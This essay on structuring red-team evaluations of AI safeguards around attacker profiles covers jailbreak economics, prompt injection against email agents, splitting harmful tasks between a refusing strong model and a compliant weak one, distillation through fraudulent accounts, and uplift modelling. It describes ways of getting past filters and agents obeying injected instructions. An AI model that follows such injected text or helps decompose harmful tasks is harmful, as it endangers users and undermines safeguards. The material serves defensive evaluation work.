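| Both filters | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Knowing the mix reduces the company's loss by 3 compared with the coin toss. But if its estimate is wrong and only 30% of attackers know trick 1, the company loses 7 with filter B. If the attackers start teaching each other their tricks, it loses 10 with filter B.

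This example is easy to solve because no attacker has a choice of trick. In general, the company has to find the best odds for each of its defences while every type of attacker reacts to those odds. If it knew which trick each type would choose, finding the odds would be a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With one type and five tricks, it can solve five such problems, one for each trick, and keep the best solution. With 37 types there are 5³⁷ combinations of choices, or about 7 × 10²⁵. Good algorithms skip most of them, but the problem is NP-hard, like the one Brückner and Scheffer faced.

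Much of the difficulty comes from attackers whose aims differ from the harm the company fears. If every attacker did as much damage as his methods allowed, a single linear programme would cover all 37 attacker types.

Attackers also affect one another. A clumsy attacker may prompt the company to change a filter that a careful one had learned to evade. Each attacker's best response therefore depends on what the others do, so the attackers are playing a game among themselves, and that game may have several equilibria. The company also has to guess how common each type of attacker is, and a tougher defence will change the mix by driving some attackers to a competitor.

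### What an attack reveals about the attacker

A company may not be able to tell an attacker's type from his attack. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by his knowledge, his power and his goal. They prove that if the system under attack is a simple linear model, then whatever we assume about two of these, some version of the third would make the observed attack his best choice. For example, a fraudster who changes only one number on a loan application may have been unable to change the others, or he may have wrongly believed that they didn't matter.

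They also wrote a program that searches for an attacker who would have produced the observed attacks. Against linear models, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but usually got the attacker wrong. On a scale where 1 is exact and 0 is no better than the starting guess, its estimate of the attacker's power scored 1.00 when the artificial data had two features and 0.07 when it had 16, even with some extra information about the attacker. Against slightly more complex models, it recovered the attacker's power and goal almost exactly on artificial data. Its estimate of the attacker's knowledge reached only about 0.5 with 12 features, and observing 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000 didn't help.

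An inaccurate estimate of the attacker can still improve defence. Choi and colleagues trained defences against the attacker their program had inferred, and generally got about 90 to 100% of the improvement they would have got from knowing the true attacker. In one test on handwritten digits they got 95 to 97%, although the program's estimate of the attacker's knowledge was hardly better than its starting guess.

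These tests had a single attacker, and the defender already knew its general form. The defender also had a copy of each input from before the attack, whereas a company that receives a suspicious prompt has no unaltered version to compare it with.

A filter can block a prompt without knowing who sent it or why. Deciding whether to ban the sender is harder, because a criminal and a security researcher may send the same text.

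### A jailbreak, or a request to fix some code?

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

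The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

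Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but at least one outside expert shared it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not being paid. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quoted, she explained that Fable had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix it, which she considered "the model working as intended".

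The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. It had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

In the two-player game, both sides know what counts as a successful attack, but here they didn't. Anthropic makes Fable's filters block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Someone who gets such a request through has bypassed the filter but may have gained nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. If testers counted every such bypass as a successful attack, a company could improve its score by making its filter less cautious.

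The payoffs also differ from those in the two-player model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks, although the company knew of no harm from the technique and the people who found it worked for one of its partners. The loss came from the response of the government, which is not a player in the model.

### One expert and a thousand novices

Once somebody has posted a jailbreak, a novice can get an expert's result, perhaps within minutes, as AISI's attack times suggest.

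Suppose 1,000 amateurs each make 100 attempts, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Each amateur has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one amateur succeeds is 63%. If that person posts the prompt, all 1,000 may get a forbidden answer before the company fixes the weakness. The attacker profile therefore has to include the whole group's budget of 100,000 attempts, not just one amateur's 100. Attackers can also pool money, so a jailbreak that costs $14,000 to develop costs $14 each if 1,000 people share the bill.

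Publishing a jailbreak also helps the company, which can read the post. A criminal who depends on a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, while a hobbyist who wants admiration has good reason to publish it. The hobbyist's jailbreak will probably spread further and stop working sooner.

Jailbreaks written for one model can also work on later ones. The security firm 0DIN keeps a collection of jailbreaks, and in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. Franco found that fixed disguises almost never worked on Fable 5, which is compatible with 0DIN's result because Franco measured how often attempts succeed, while 0DIN counted techniques that work at all. The count also doesn't measure how much harm each of the 11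 could do. Anthropic stated at the time that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic includes the ease of sharing. The scale adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond his existing tools
- how many different attacks it works for
- how much effort and skill it takes to use
- how easily an attacker can obtain it

A technique scores zero on the last of these if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the maximum score if it is public. A single post can therefore raise the rating overnight without any change to the model or the technique.

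Other people's tools and posts can make the same attack more or less dangerous over time, so a red team's result needs a date. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but today it would score zero for the advantage it gives, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

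### When the user is the victim

Prompt injection involves a third party, the user, in addition to the thief who attacks and the company that defends. The user has the most to lose, and decides which accounts the agent can open and whether it must ask for approval before it sends anything.

A user's interests differ from the company's. Suppose an email agent requires its user to approve every message, which takes him 5 minutes a day. Without approvals, a thief would succeed against him about once in 10,000 days, and he would spend 100 hours dealing with the theft. That averages 0.6 minutes a day, so he sensibly switches approvals off. If a million users do the same, the company has about 100 thefts a day to deal with, even though the thief hasn't found a better attack. A test with approvals on would then measure the robustness of a system that hardly anyone uses.

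Users also limit which filters a company can install, because many would switch to a less secure agent that got their work done. The filter PIGuard, for example, roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that an agent completed. The test should therefore measure how much useful work the agent does, as well as how often it obeys the thief.

The thief may not learn that his email worked until the stolen messages arrive, and if nothing arrives, he can't tell whether a filter caught the email or the agent never read it. But one text can reach many victims. If he puts it on a public web page, agents from several companies may read it, and he doesn't have to deceive the most robust ones. If 1,000 agents visit the page and 5% of them run on a model that obeys the text, he has 50 victims, even if the other 950 all ignore it. A company whose own agent ignores the text can truthfully report a success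 rate of zero, but that rate doesn't measure how profitable the attack is.

### Work split between models

A red team usually attacks one company's system, but an attacker can use several companies' systems. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies harmful tasks that consist of a difficult but innocent part and an easy but harmful part. A strong model that refuses harmful requests can do the first part, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse them can do the second. The strong model never produces a forbidden answer, so the attacker doesn't need to jailbreak it.

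In one of their tests, models had to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. The 300 cases paired each of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model in the table, scored 0% alone. The middle column shows the weaker model's better result from two methods, one of which split the task into parts but gave them all to that same model.

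| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

The result is clearest for Llama 2 70B. Neither model was much use alone, and dividing the task helped little until a second model was used. The two Mistral models succeeded about a quarter of the time on their own, so they are poor examples of individually safe models. Jones and colleagues also found gains for hacking scripts, manipulative tweets and explicit images.

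The problems were artificial, and a language model marked the answers, but marking errors can't easily explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The models are now old, and today's open-weight models could solve many of these programming problems without help, so the strong model would add less on this test. The method matters for tasks that only the best closed models can do, and those tasks change with every release.

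If Jones and colleagues had counted only harmful replies from Claude, they would have recorded no successes. To detect this kind of misuse, a tester has to compare what an attacker achieves with and without the strong model.

The espionage group divided its work similarly within a single model. Its software broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude without revealing the wider plan. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. The company eventually noticed the campaign because it went on for so long, with thousands of requests and several operations per second at its peak. A test that judges one request at a time would probably have passed most of those requests.

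### Work split between accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a far larger operation. **Distillation** means training one model on another's answers, which developers do with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs.

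The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which needn't look suspicious for a busy programmer. Many of the prompts were harmless on their own, such as a request for careful data analysis. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, including shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of similar prompts about the same narrow skills. Services that resell access made the campaigns harder to recognise. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, so the chance of losing an account, which limits the attacker in the formula for repeated attempts, hardly mattered.

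An attack success rate would be meaningless here, because these attackers wanted Claude to do what it does for every customer. Refusal training doesn't stop them, and any improvement to the model gives them more reason to copy it. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. To test safeguards against copying, a red team would need many accounts and a different measure of success, such as how much a model improves after training on the answers the team collected before the company noticed.

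### Can one worst-case player stand for them all?

A defender of the two-player model can reply that a sufficiently strong attacker covers all the weaker ones. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) reason this way in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. They test network intrusion detectors against an attacker who knows the whole model, though they admit that outsiders normally can't even query such a detector. They argue that a detector that withstands this attacker will be even more valuable against realistic intruders.

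This reply works well for attackers who merely optimise badly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, the Gmail study, points out that an attacker who doesn't compute gradients can still make random changes and keep the best. A system that withstands a thorough gradient search will probably withstand this cruder search too, provided that the gradients were not obfuscated.

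The reply can also cover attackers who share what they know, if the single player has all their knowledge and all their attempts. Testing against each attacker separately would not be enough, because Dana's stolen weights and Emil's knowledge of the filter together allow attacks that neither could design alone.

Preparing for such a player leaves the company facing the first mix of attackers worse off by 3 per attack. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A company that lacks the resources to stop every attacker may do more good by stopping most of them.

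A worst-case attacker can't represent the user who switched off the approvals, because that user isn't trying to cause harm. Letting the attacker choose the user's settings too wouldn't solve this, because a user who did whatever the thief wanted would forward the messages himself, and every agent would fail the test.

The reply also assumes that one ranking of attacks, from least to most harmful, fits every attacker. Even a very clever player who wants forbidden answers won't behave like a company that wants good answers to ordinary questions. A player who tried to maximise the developer's total losses would pursue only the most damaging goal and leave the others untested. Adding a separate worst-case player for each goal would solve this, but then the tester would be using several attacker profiles again.

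Finally, even the strongest possible attack on one system can't reveal the harm an attacker could do by combining it with other models. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3 Opus resisted every direct request and still made the weaker models more dangerous. A tester would catch many such combinations by giving the attacker the best open-weight model available, but can't include models that don't exist yet. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep red-teaming a model for as long as it is in use, since any new release by another company could make the older model more useful to an attacker.

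## How could attacker profiles structure a red-team evaluation?

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that answers questions and reads its users' email, and that business customers can fine-tune. The company could organise its red-team tests around attacker profiles in six steps:

1. Name the harm that the safeguards should prevent.
2. Choose five or six attacker profiles.
3. Fix the access and budget for each.
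4. Let the testers adapt their attacks.
5. Record what each success cost and what the attacker gained from it.
6. State which profiles the final claim covers.

Much of this section draws on two 2025 publications. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular retests, and decide whether all of this is enough. The process has to suit any kind of threat, so developers choose which attackers to consider. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the same steps for a hypothetical assistant and one kind of attacker. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

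### Naming the harm

Most companies already have rules for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks. The Institute suggests rewriting each rule as a requirement for the safeguards. In this example, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. A red team can test whether the safeguards meet that requirement, while the original rule only describes how users should behave.

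The requirement also needs a numerical threshold, because no company can expect to stop every attack. Clymer and colleagues set a threshold for the expected harm that the assistant adds, measured for example in deaths per year or money lost. They then narrow a broad category such as cyberattacks to one route to harm, such as writing a computer virus, and have experts write requests that someone following that route would make. If there are too many routes to cover, the developer can pick a task that is unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with the other tasks either.

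The company in this example names two harms, which are help with a destructive virus and the theft of users' private messages.

### Six profiles

The company might choose these profiles. The budgets are invented, except that $30,000 is the limit Clymer and colleagues set for a novice.

| Profile | Goal | Knowledge | Power | Attempt budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Usable help with a virus | Replies, and jailbreaks that others post or sell | Writes prompts | Six months and $30,000 |
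| Hacking expert | Usable help with a virus | Replies, and enough skill to spot a wrong answer | Writes prompts, and gives easy parts of the work to open-weight models | Six months and $200,000 |
| Former employee | Usable help with a virus | Replies and the filter's design | Writes prompts | 10,000 prompts and five accounts |
| Email thief | The agent forwards a stranger's messages | Replies from the same agent on his own account | Writes an email that the agent will read | 200 rehearsals, then two tries per victim |
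| Fine-tuning customer | A version of the model that doesn't refuse | Replies and public documentation | Uploads training examples and writes prompts | 20 training runs |
| Weight thief | Usable help with a virus | The weights, but not the filter's design | Changes the weights | $100,000 of computing, with no account to lose |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The novice in this profile could spend more than twice that, so the result doesn't show that either model would withstand his attacks.

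"Novice" can also mean someone inexperienced in the harmful subject or someone inexperienced at jailbreaking. Somebody who knows nothing about viruses may be very good at jailbreaking, and a professional hacker may never have tried it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks scores the two skills separately. Clymer and colleagues define a novice by inexperience in the harmful subject, but hire red-teamers for their skill at evading safeguards. This is a sensible way to make the test harder than the real threat, since a novice can borrow or buy a jailbreak more easily than learn the subject.

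### Access, time and pay

A red team usually has only weeks to work, while real attackers may have years. Clymer and colleagues compensate by giving testers at least as much access and information as the attackers would have. Testers may search the internet, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets. They may also attempt the harmful requests in any order and start with the easiest, although a real attacker writing a virus would need particular answers at particular times.

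Testers also need a reason to try hard. In the example safety case, contractors get a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. Contractors are not allowed to own shares in the company, because a shareholder could lose money if a successful attack delayed the release.

Account bans are hard to test because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends little time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore run two tests. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty to their record for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the company's identity checks. If a tester needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak and would have lost four accounts, and each account takes 10 hours to replace,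 the attack takes 70 hours in total. Experts have to estimate the time for methods that testers can't legally use, such as buying stolen identities.

The company must also decide what kind of account its testers use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester with a flagged account may therefore face a stricter system than an attacker with a new one. A profile should specify whether the attacker can start again with a new account.

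Within these limits, testers should be free to change their attacks as they learn. A fixed list of old jailbreaks is only a quick first check. The tests also continue after release, since people will find and share jailbreaks that no tester had seen.

### What did the attacker get?

Clymer and colleagues draw a curve for each tester that shows how many harmful requests the model has fulfilled after each hour of work. The company can read the results for a 5-hour and a 50-hour attacker from the same curve, so it doesn't need a separate test for every time limit.

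In one red-team evaluation, each answer is graded from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the same model would give without safeguards. The grade depends partly on what the testers already know. A tester who knows the right answer can see where the model went wrong and ask again, which a novice could not do. In the main version of the test, the testers don't know the answers in advance but may submit as many attempts as they like, subject to a rate limit. A more realistic version would penalise each wrong submission, because a real attacker who followed bad instructions would lose time.

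A single successful answer may also be a fluke. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks and 5 defences on several measures, including how consistently an attack works, and their conclusions often differed from what the attack success rate alone suggested.

Grading matters because a jailbreak can make a model less capable, a loss researchers call the **jailbreak tax**. The model may have to decode a disguised question or keep up a complicated role while it works out the answer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models. The researchers used five sets of harmless multiple-choice biology questions, tried ten ways of asking for each answer, and kept the best score for each jailbreak.

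When jailbroken, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. So an attacker would get more from a jailbroken strong model than from an older one that answered freely.

The average includes many jailbreaks that no longer get past Anthropic's filters. Zhu and colleagues tested this separately on three of the models with 25 harmful biology prompts:

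| Type of jailbreak | Prompts that got past the filter | Score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Closest competitor | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most others | Close to none | Varied widely |

The AI Security Institute reported the automated search attack in February 2026. A test that counted only evasions could rate a cipher that gets 92% of prompts past the filter as highly as this search, although answers to the cipher prompts would be much less reliable. However, the attack that was best at evading the filter did very little damage to the answers, and the search's prompts did not damage the answers more when they were better at evading the filter.

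Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. That seems right, because a company has to prepare for the best jailbreak an attacker can get, not the average one. The loss of capability may still matter for some tasks. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. A preliminary test on an agent's task found an average loss of 40% with some of the jailbreaks. The study covers only one company's models and assumes that harmless questions are a fair substitute for harmful ones.

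An accurate answer may also not help an attacker who could have got it elsewhere. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that lets an attacker do no more than he could with his existing tools gets the lowest rating, however many tasks it works on or easy it is to use. The score for this kind of gain also falls if the model produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the good ones.

### From hours to expected harm

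Knowing that a jailbreak takes 40 days doesn't tell a company whether it may release the model. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with an **uplift model**, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. They write the expected harm per year as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, *D* is the average damage if one succeeds, *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time *t*. The uplift is the value of R with the safeguarded assistant minus its value with no assistant at all.

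Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose an attacker without safeguards in his way can make *Q* useful requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days. Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

In words, he makes the same progress but reaches each point later. Some attackers will give up first.

In an invented case, 100 people a year try to write a virus. Each needs 100 answers from an AI assistant, can use 5 a day, and has a 10% chance of success after getting them all. Without safeguards this takes 20 days, and 60 of the 100 are that patient, so 6 succeed on average. If safeguards add 40 days, only 15 people persist and 1.5 succeed. Learning the same things without AI would take much longer, and if 2 of the 100 would persist, 0.2 would succeed anyway. The assistant therefore adds 5.8 successful attacks a year without safeguards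 and 1.3 with them. If the company's threshold is one added successful attack a year, it needs better safeguards.

The formula also shows why developers worry so much about universal jailbreaks. *E*(*r*) keeps growing with *r* if every request needs a new jailbreak, but once somebody finds a universal one, the remaining requests add almost nothing to *E*(*r*).

In the example safety case, the company has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access if its tests predict that the risk will pass the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to reach the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their work. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes two days, and the researchers leave such cases as an open problem.

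The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. According to the paper, the model's main use is to let developers set thresholds that make clear what a test result means for a release. The calculation is more useful for finding out which guess matters most than for its exact answer, which is easy to trust too much. In the invented case, the answer depends almost entirely on how patient the attackers are, which no red team can measure.

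### No breaks in 40 scenarios

Suppose the testers playing the email thief make 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and every attempt fails. A scenario counts as vulnerable if this attacker would break it within 200 attempts. The earlier calculation for failed attempts also works for scenarios. If a share *u* of all possible scenarios is vulnerable, a random sample of 40 will include no vulnerable ones with probability (1 − *u*)⁴⁰, which is 5% when *u* is about 7.2%.

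The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 7% of scenarios are vulnerable. This limit is based on the 40 scenarios rather than the 8,000 attempts, because the 200 attempts in each scenario all face the same task, tools and instructions. Using all 8,000 would wrongly give an upper limit of 0.04%. If 5% of scenarios were vulnerable, there would still be a 13% chance that none of them was among the 40, and more attempts in the same 40 wouldn't reduce that chance.

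More attempts can reveal attacks that rarely work, but the company needs more scenarios to lower the limit for scenarios. It would need 299 scenarios without a single break to bring that limit below 1%.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, with safeguards on, every attack failed in the 129 browser scenarios described earlier. This gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would have made this limit ten times lower.

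Even these limits are valid only if the scenarios are a random sample of the situations an agent will meet, but testers normally choose them by hand. If none of the scenarios includes a calendar invitation, the result doesn't measure how the agent responds to instructions hidden in one.

### Novices and experts

Which system appears safer can depend on the attacker profile. Suppose that in tests, 2% of novices and 60% of experts break system A, while 8% of novices and 20% of experts break system B. The company expects 1,000 novices and 5 experts to attack.

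| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches by 1,000 novices | 20 | 80 |
| Breaches by 5 experts | 3 | 1 |
| Total breaches | 23 | 81 |
| Total harm if an expert's breach counts 50 times as much | 170 | 130 |

System A has far fewer breaches, but B is safer if an expert's breach does 50 times as much harm as a novice's. A single attack success rate for all attackers, 2.3% for A and 8.1% for B, would not show this.

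The figure of 50 is a guess, but the company doesn't need to know it exactly. If an expert's breach does *w* times as much harm as a novice's, the total is 20 + 3*w* for A and 80 + *w* for B. The two are equal when *w* is 30. The number of experts is also uncertain. With *n* experts, B is safer whenever *n* × *w* is more than 150. If the company's advisers think there are between 2 and 10 experts and that each breach does 100 to 500 times as much harm, B is safer throughout the range. If they think *w* could be anywhere from 10 to 50, the tests don't show which is safer, and the company should say so. Leaving out the weights would still involve a guess, because counting every breach equally means assuming that *w* is 1.

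The weight given to a breach should reflect only the harm that the assistant adds. An expert who could have written a virus without the assistant may save only a few weeks, so his breach could count for less than his skill suggests.

The success rates may be just as uncertain as the weights. If 1 of 50 novice testers breaks system A, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 11%. If 3 of 5 experts break it, the interval runs from 15% to 95%. A company choosing between A and B might learn more by hiring another 20 experts than by debating the value of *w*.

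### What a bug bounty tests

A bug bounty lets a company test a model against many more people than it could employ. Its rules amount to an attacker profile, though often an unusual one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biosafety questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat, in OpenAI's Codex desktop app, without setting off moderation.

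A criminal has more freedom than that. He can use a different prompt for each question, build up to a request over a long conversation, or accept a few flags on an account he doesn't mind losing. If nobody had won the prize, that would have been some evidence that there was no easy universal jailbreak, but not that these other methods would fail. OpenAI said it might pay smaller sums for partial successes, which gives people a reason to report some of them.

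The size of the reward affects who takes part. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the company turned the programme into a permanent private one in July, added GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000. FAR.AI's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that finding a universal jailbreak costs at least $14,000. If so, someone who works only for the money would need at least a 56% chance of winning to break even under the old reward, and at least 28% under the new one.

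A bounty that nobody wins also gives no upper limit like the 7% above unless somebody counts the failed attempts. Ten people may have tried for an hour, or a thousand for a month. The company could ask participants to record their hours and attempts.

Gray Swan's one-week contest for Anthropic did count attempts. Participants tried prompt injections in 11 scenarios against models whose names they didn't know. Only 0.19% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 worked, compared with 3.08% of those on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These results are useful for comparing models under the same rules, but the percentages depend partly on those rules. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so someone who found a reliable attack couldn't raise the rate by repeating it. The contest also differs from the situation of the thief in the company's table, who knows which agent he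 is attacking and can rehearse on it.

Bounties can run before or after release. Anthropic once invited researchers to attack filters it had not yet released, which gave it a chance to fix them before any criminal saw them. Clymer and colleagues also suggest running a bounty after release, when it can serve as the continuous test through which the company learns of new jailbreaks.

### Whom the safeguards are meant to stop

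Developers have started to specify which attackers they are considering. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of risk from chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic puts Sonnet 5 below the second level but treats it as if it had reached the first, and protects it with filters, a bug bounty and other measures. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much the model could speed up the work of people who already have the expertise.

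OpenAI describes a similar aim for biology. For the general public, its models should give high-level explanations that are useful to experts but leave out the details a novice would need to do harm. A system built this way could easily resemble system A. An expert may be able to fill in the missing details, so a red team of novices would overestimate the protection.

These descriptions cover only the education and resources in an attacker's profile. They omit how many attempts he gets and whether he knows how the filter works. A red team would have to add both before it could test the claim.

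Anthropic defines what Fable 5's hacking filters should block by the type of request, not the type of person making it. The filters should block ransomware and other plainly harmful work. For now, they should also block penetration testing, because Anthropic can't yet reliably limit it to legitimate professionals. They should also stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. This last limit changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, so finding a flaw that counts as a breach in June may be acceptable in December. These filters don't cover fraud that involves no hacking, so a tester who got help with such a scam would not have shown that they failed.

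*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, observes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends a separate report for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also outlines combined "safeguard levels" that would show whether a system's protection is adequate against different kinds of attacker. Customers and governments could easily compare these levels. But combining results requires weights, and the choice between A and B depends on those weights, so a company should also publish the result for each profile.

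The company in this example could claim: "In November 2026, 40 testers attacked our chat service with the access and budget of the novice profile. None got usable answers to more than 5 of our 100 test requests. We did not test fine-tuning customers or anyone who has the weights." By the same calculation as for the scenarios, up to 7% of such attackers might still succeed, or about 70 out of 1,000 novices.

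The claim also needs a plan for retesting, since Anthropic thinks somebody will likely find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's safeguards eventually. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers show their full justification to relevant outsiders for criticism and sees value in publishing a version without the sensitive details.

### Too many profiles, and training to the test

Critics could fairly object that the number of profiles soon becomes unmanageable. The table given earlier has 15 realistic combinations of knowledge and power. Combining these with two harms and three budget sizes gives 90 profiles. Testing just one profile with 40 testers, each spending a novice's budget of $30,000, would cost $1.2 million before wages.

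Most combinations of goal, knowledge, power and budget don't need their own test. Plotting attack success against time covers all three budgets at once, which leaves 30 combinations. The company can drop any power that its product doesn't offer, such as writing the start of the model's reply. Where two attackers have the same goal, power and budget and one knows everything the other does, it can test mainly the better-informed one and run a low-effort attack for the other as a check. Six profiles won't cover everything that remains, but if the company lists what it left out, its claim will be narrower without being false. When it adds a feature, such as access to a user's calendar, it may need a seventh profile.

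A more serious objection is that developers will train their models to withstand the chosen profiles. This is partly what the test is for, since it should lead companies to make their assistants hard to break for anyone with a novice's access and budget. Publishing a profile reveals the attacker's resources but not the prompts he will use. The result becomes misleading when the model learns to recognise those prompts.

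Clymer and colleagues forbid the developer to train on the red team's prompts, except through the routine repairs that would also follow a real attack. In their example, these repairs run every 24 hours. A red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in that time, while a real attacker could use only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore also makes repairs whenever a tester has obtained as many answers as an attacker could use in a day (three in the example). OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with new automated attacks and with jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which show whether past repairs still work.

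Even when the prompts are secret, a developer may neglect the attackers that nobody tests. System A's results are what one would expect if its developer had trained hard against novices and ignored experts. An outside evaluator can make such neglect riskier by adding one profile that the developer doesn't know about in advance. In next year's evaluation, the thief might hide his instructions in a calendar invitation, or the former employee might know how the company decides which accounts to ban instead of how its filter works.
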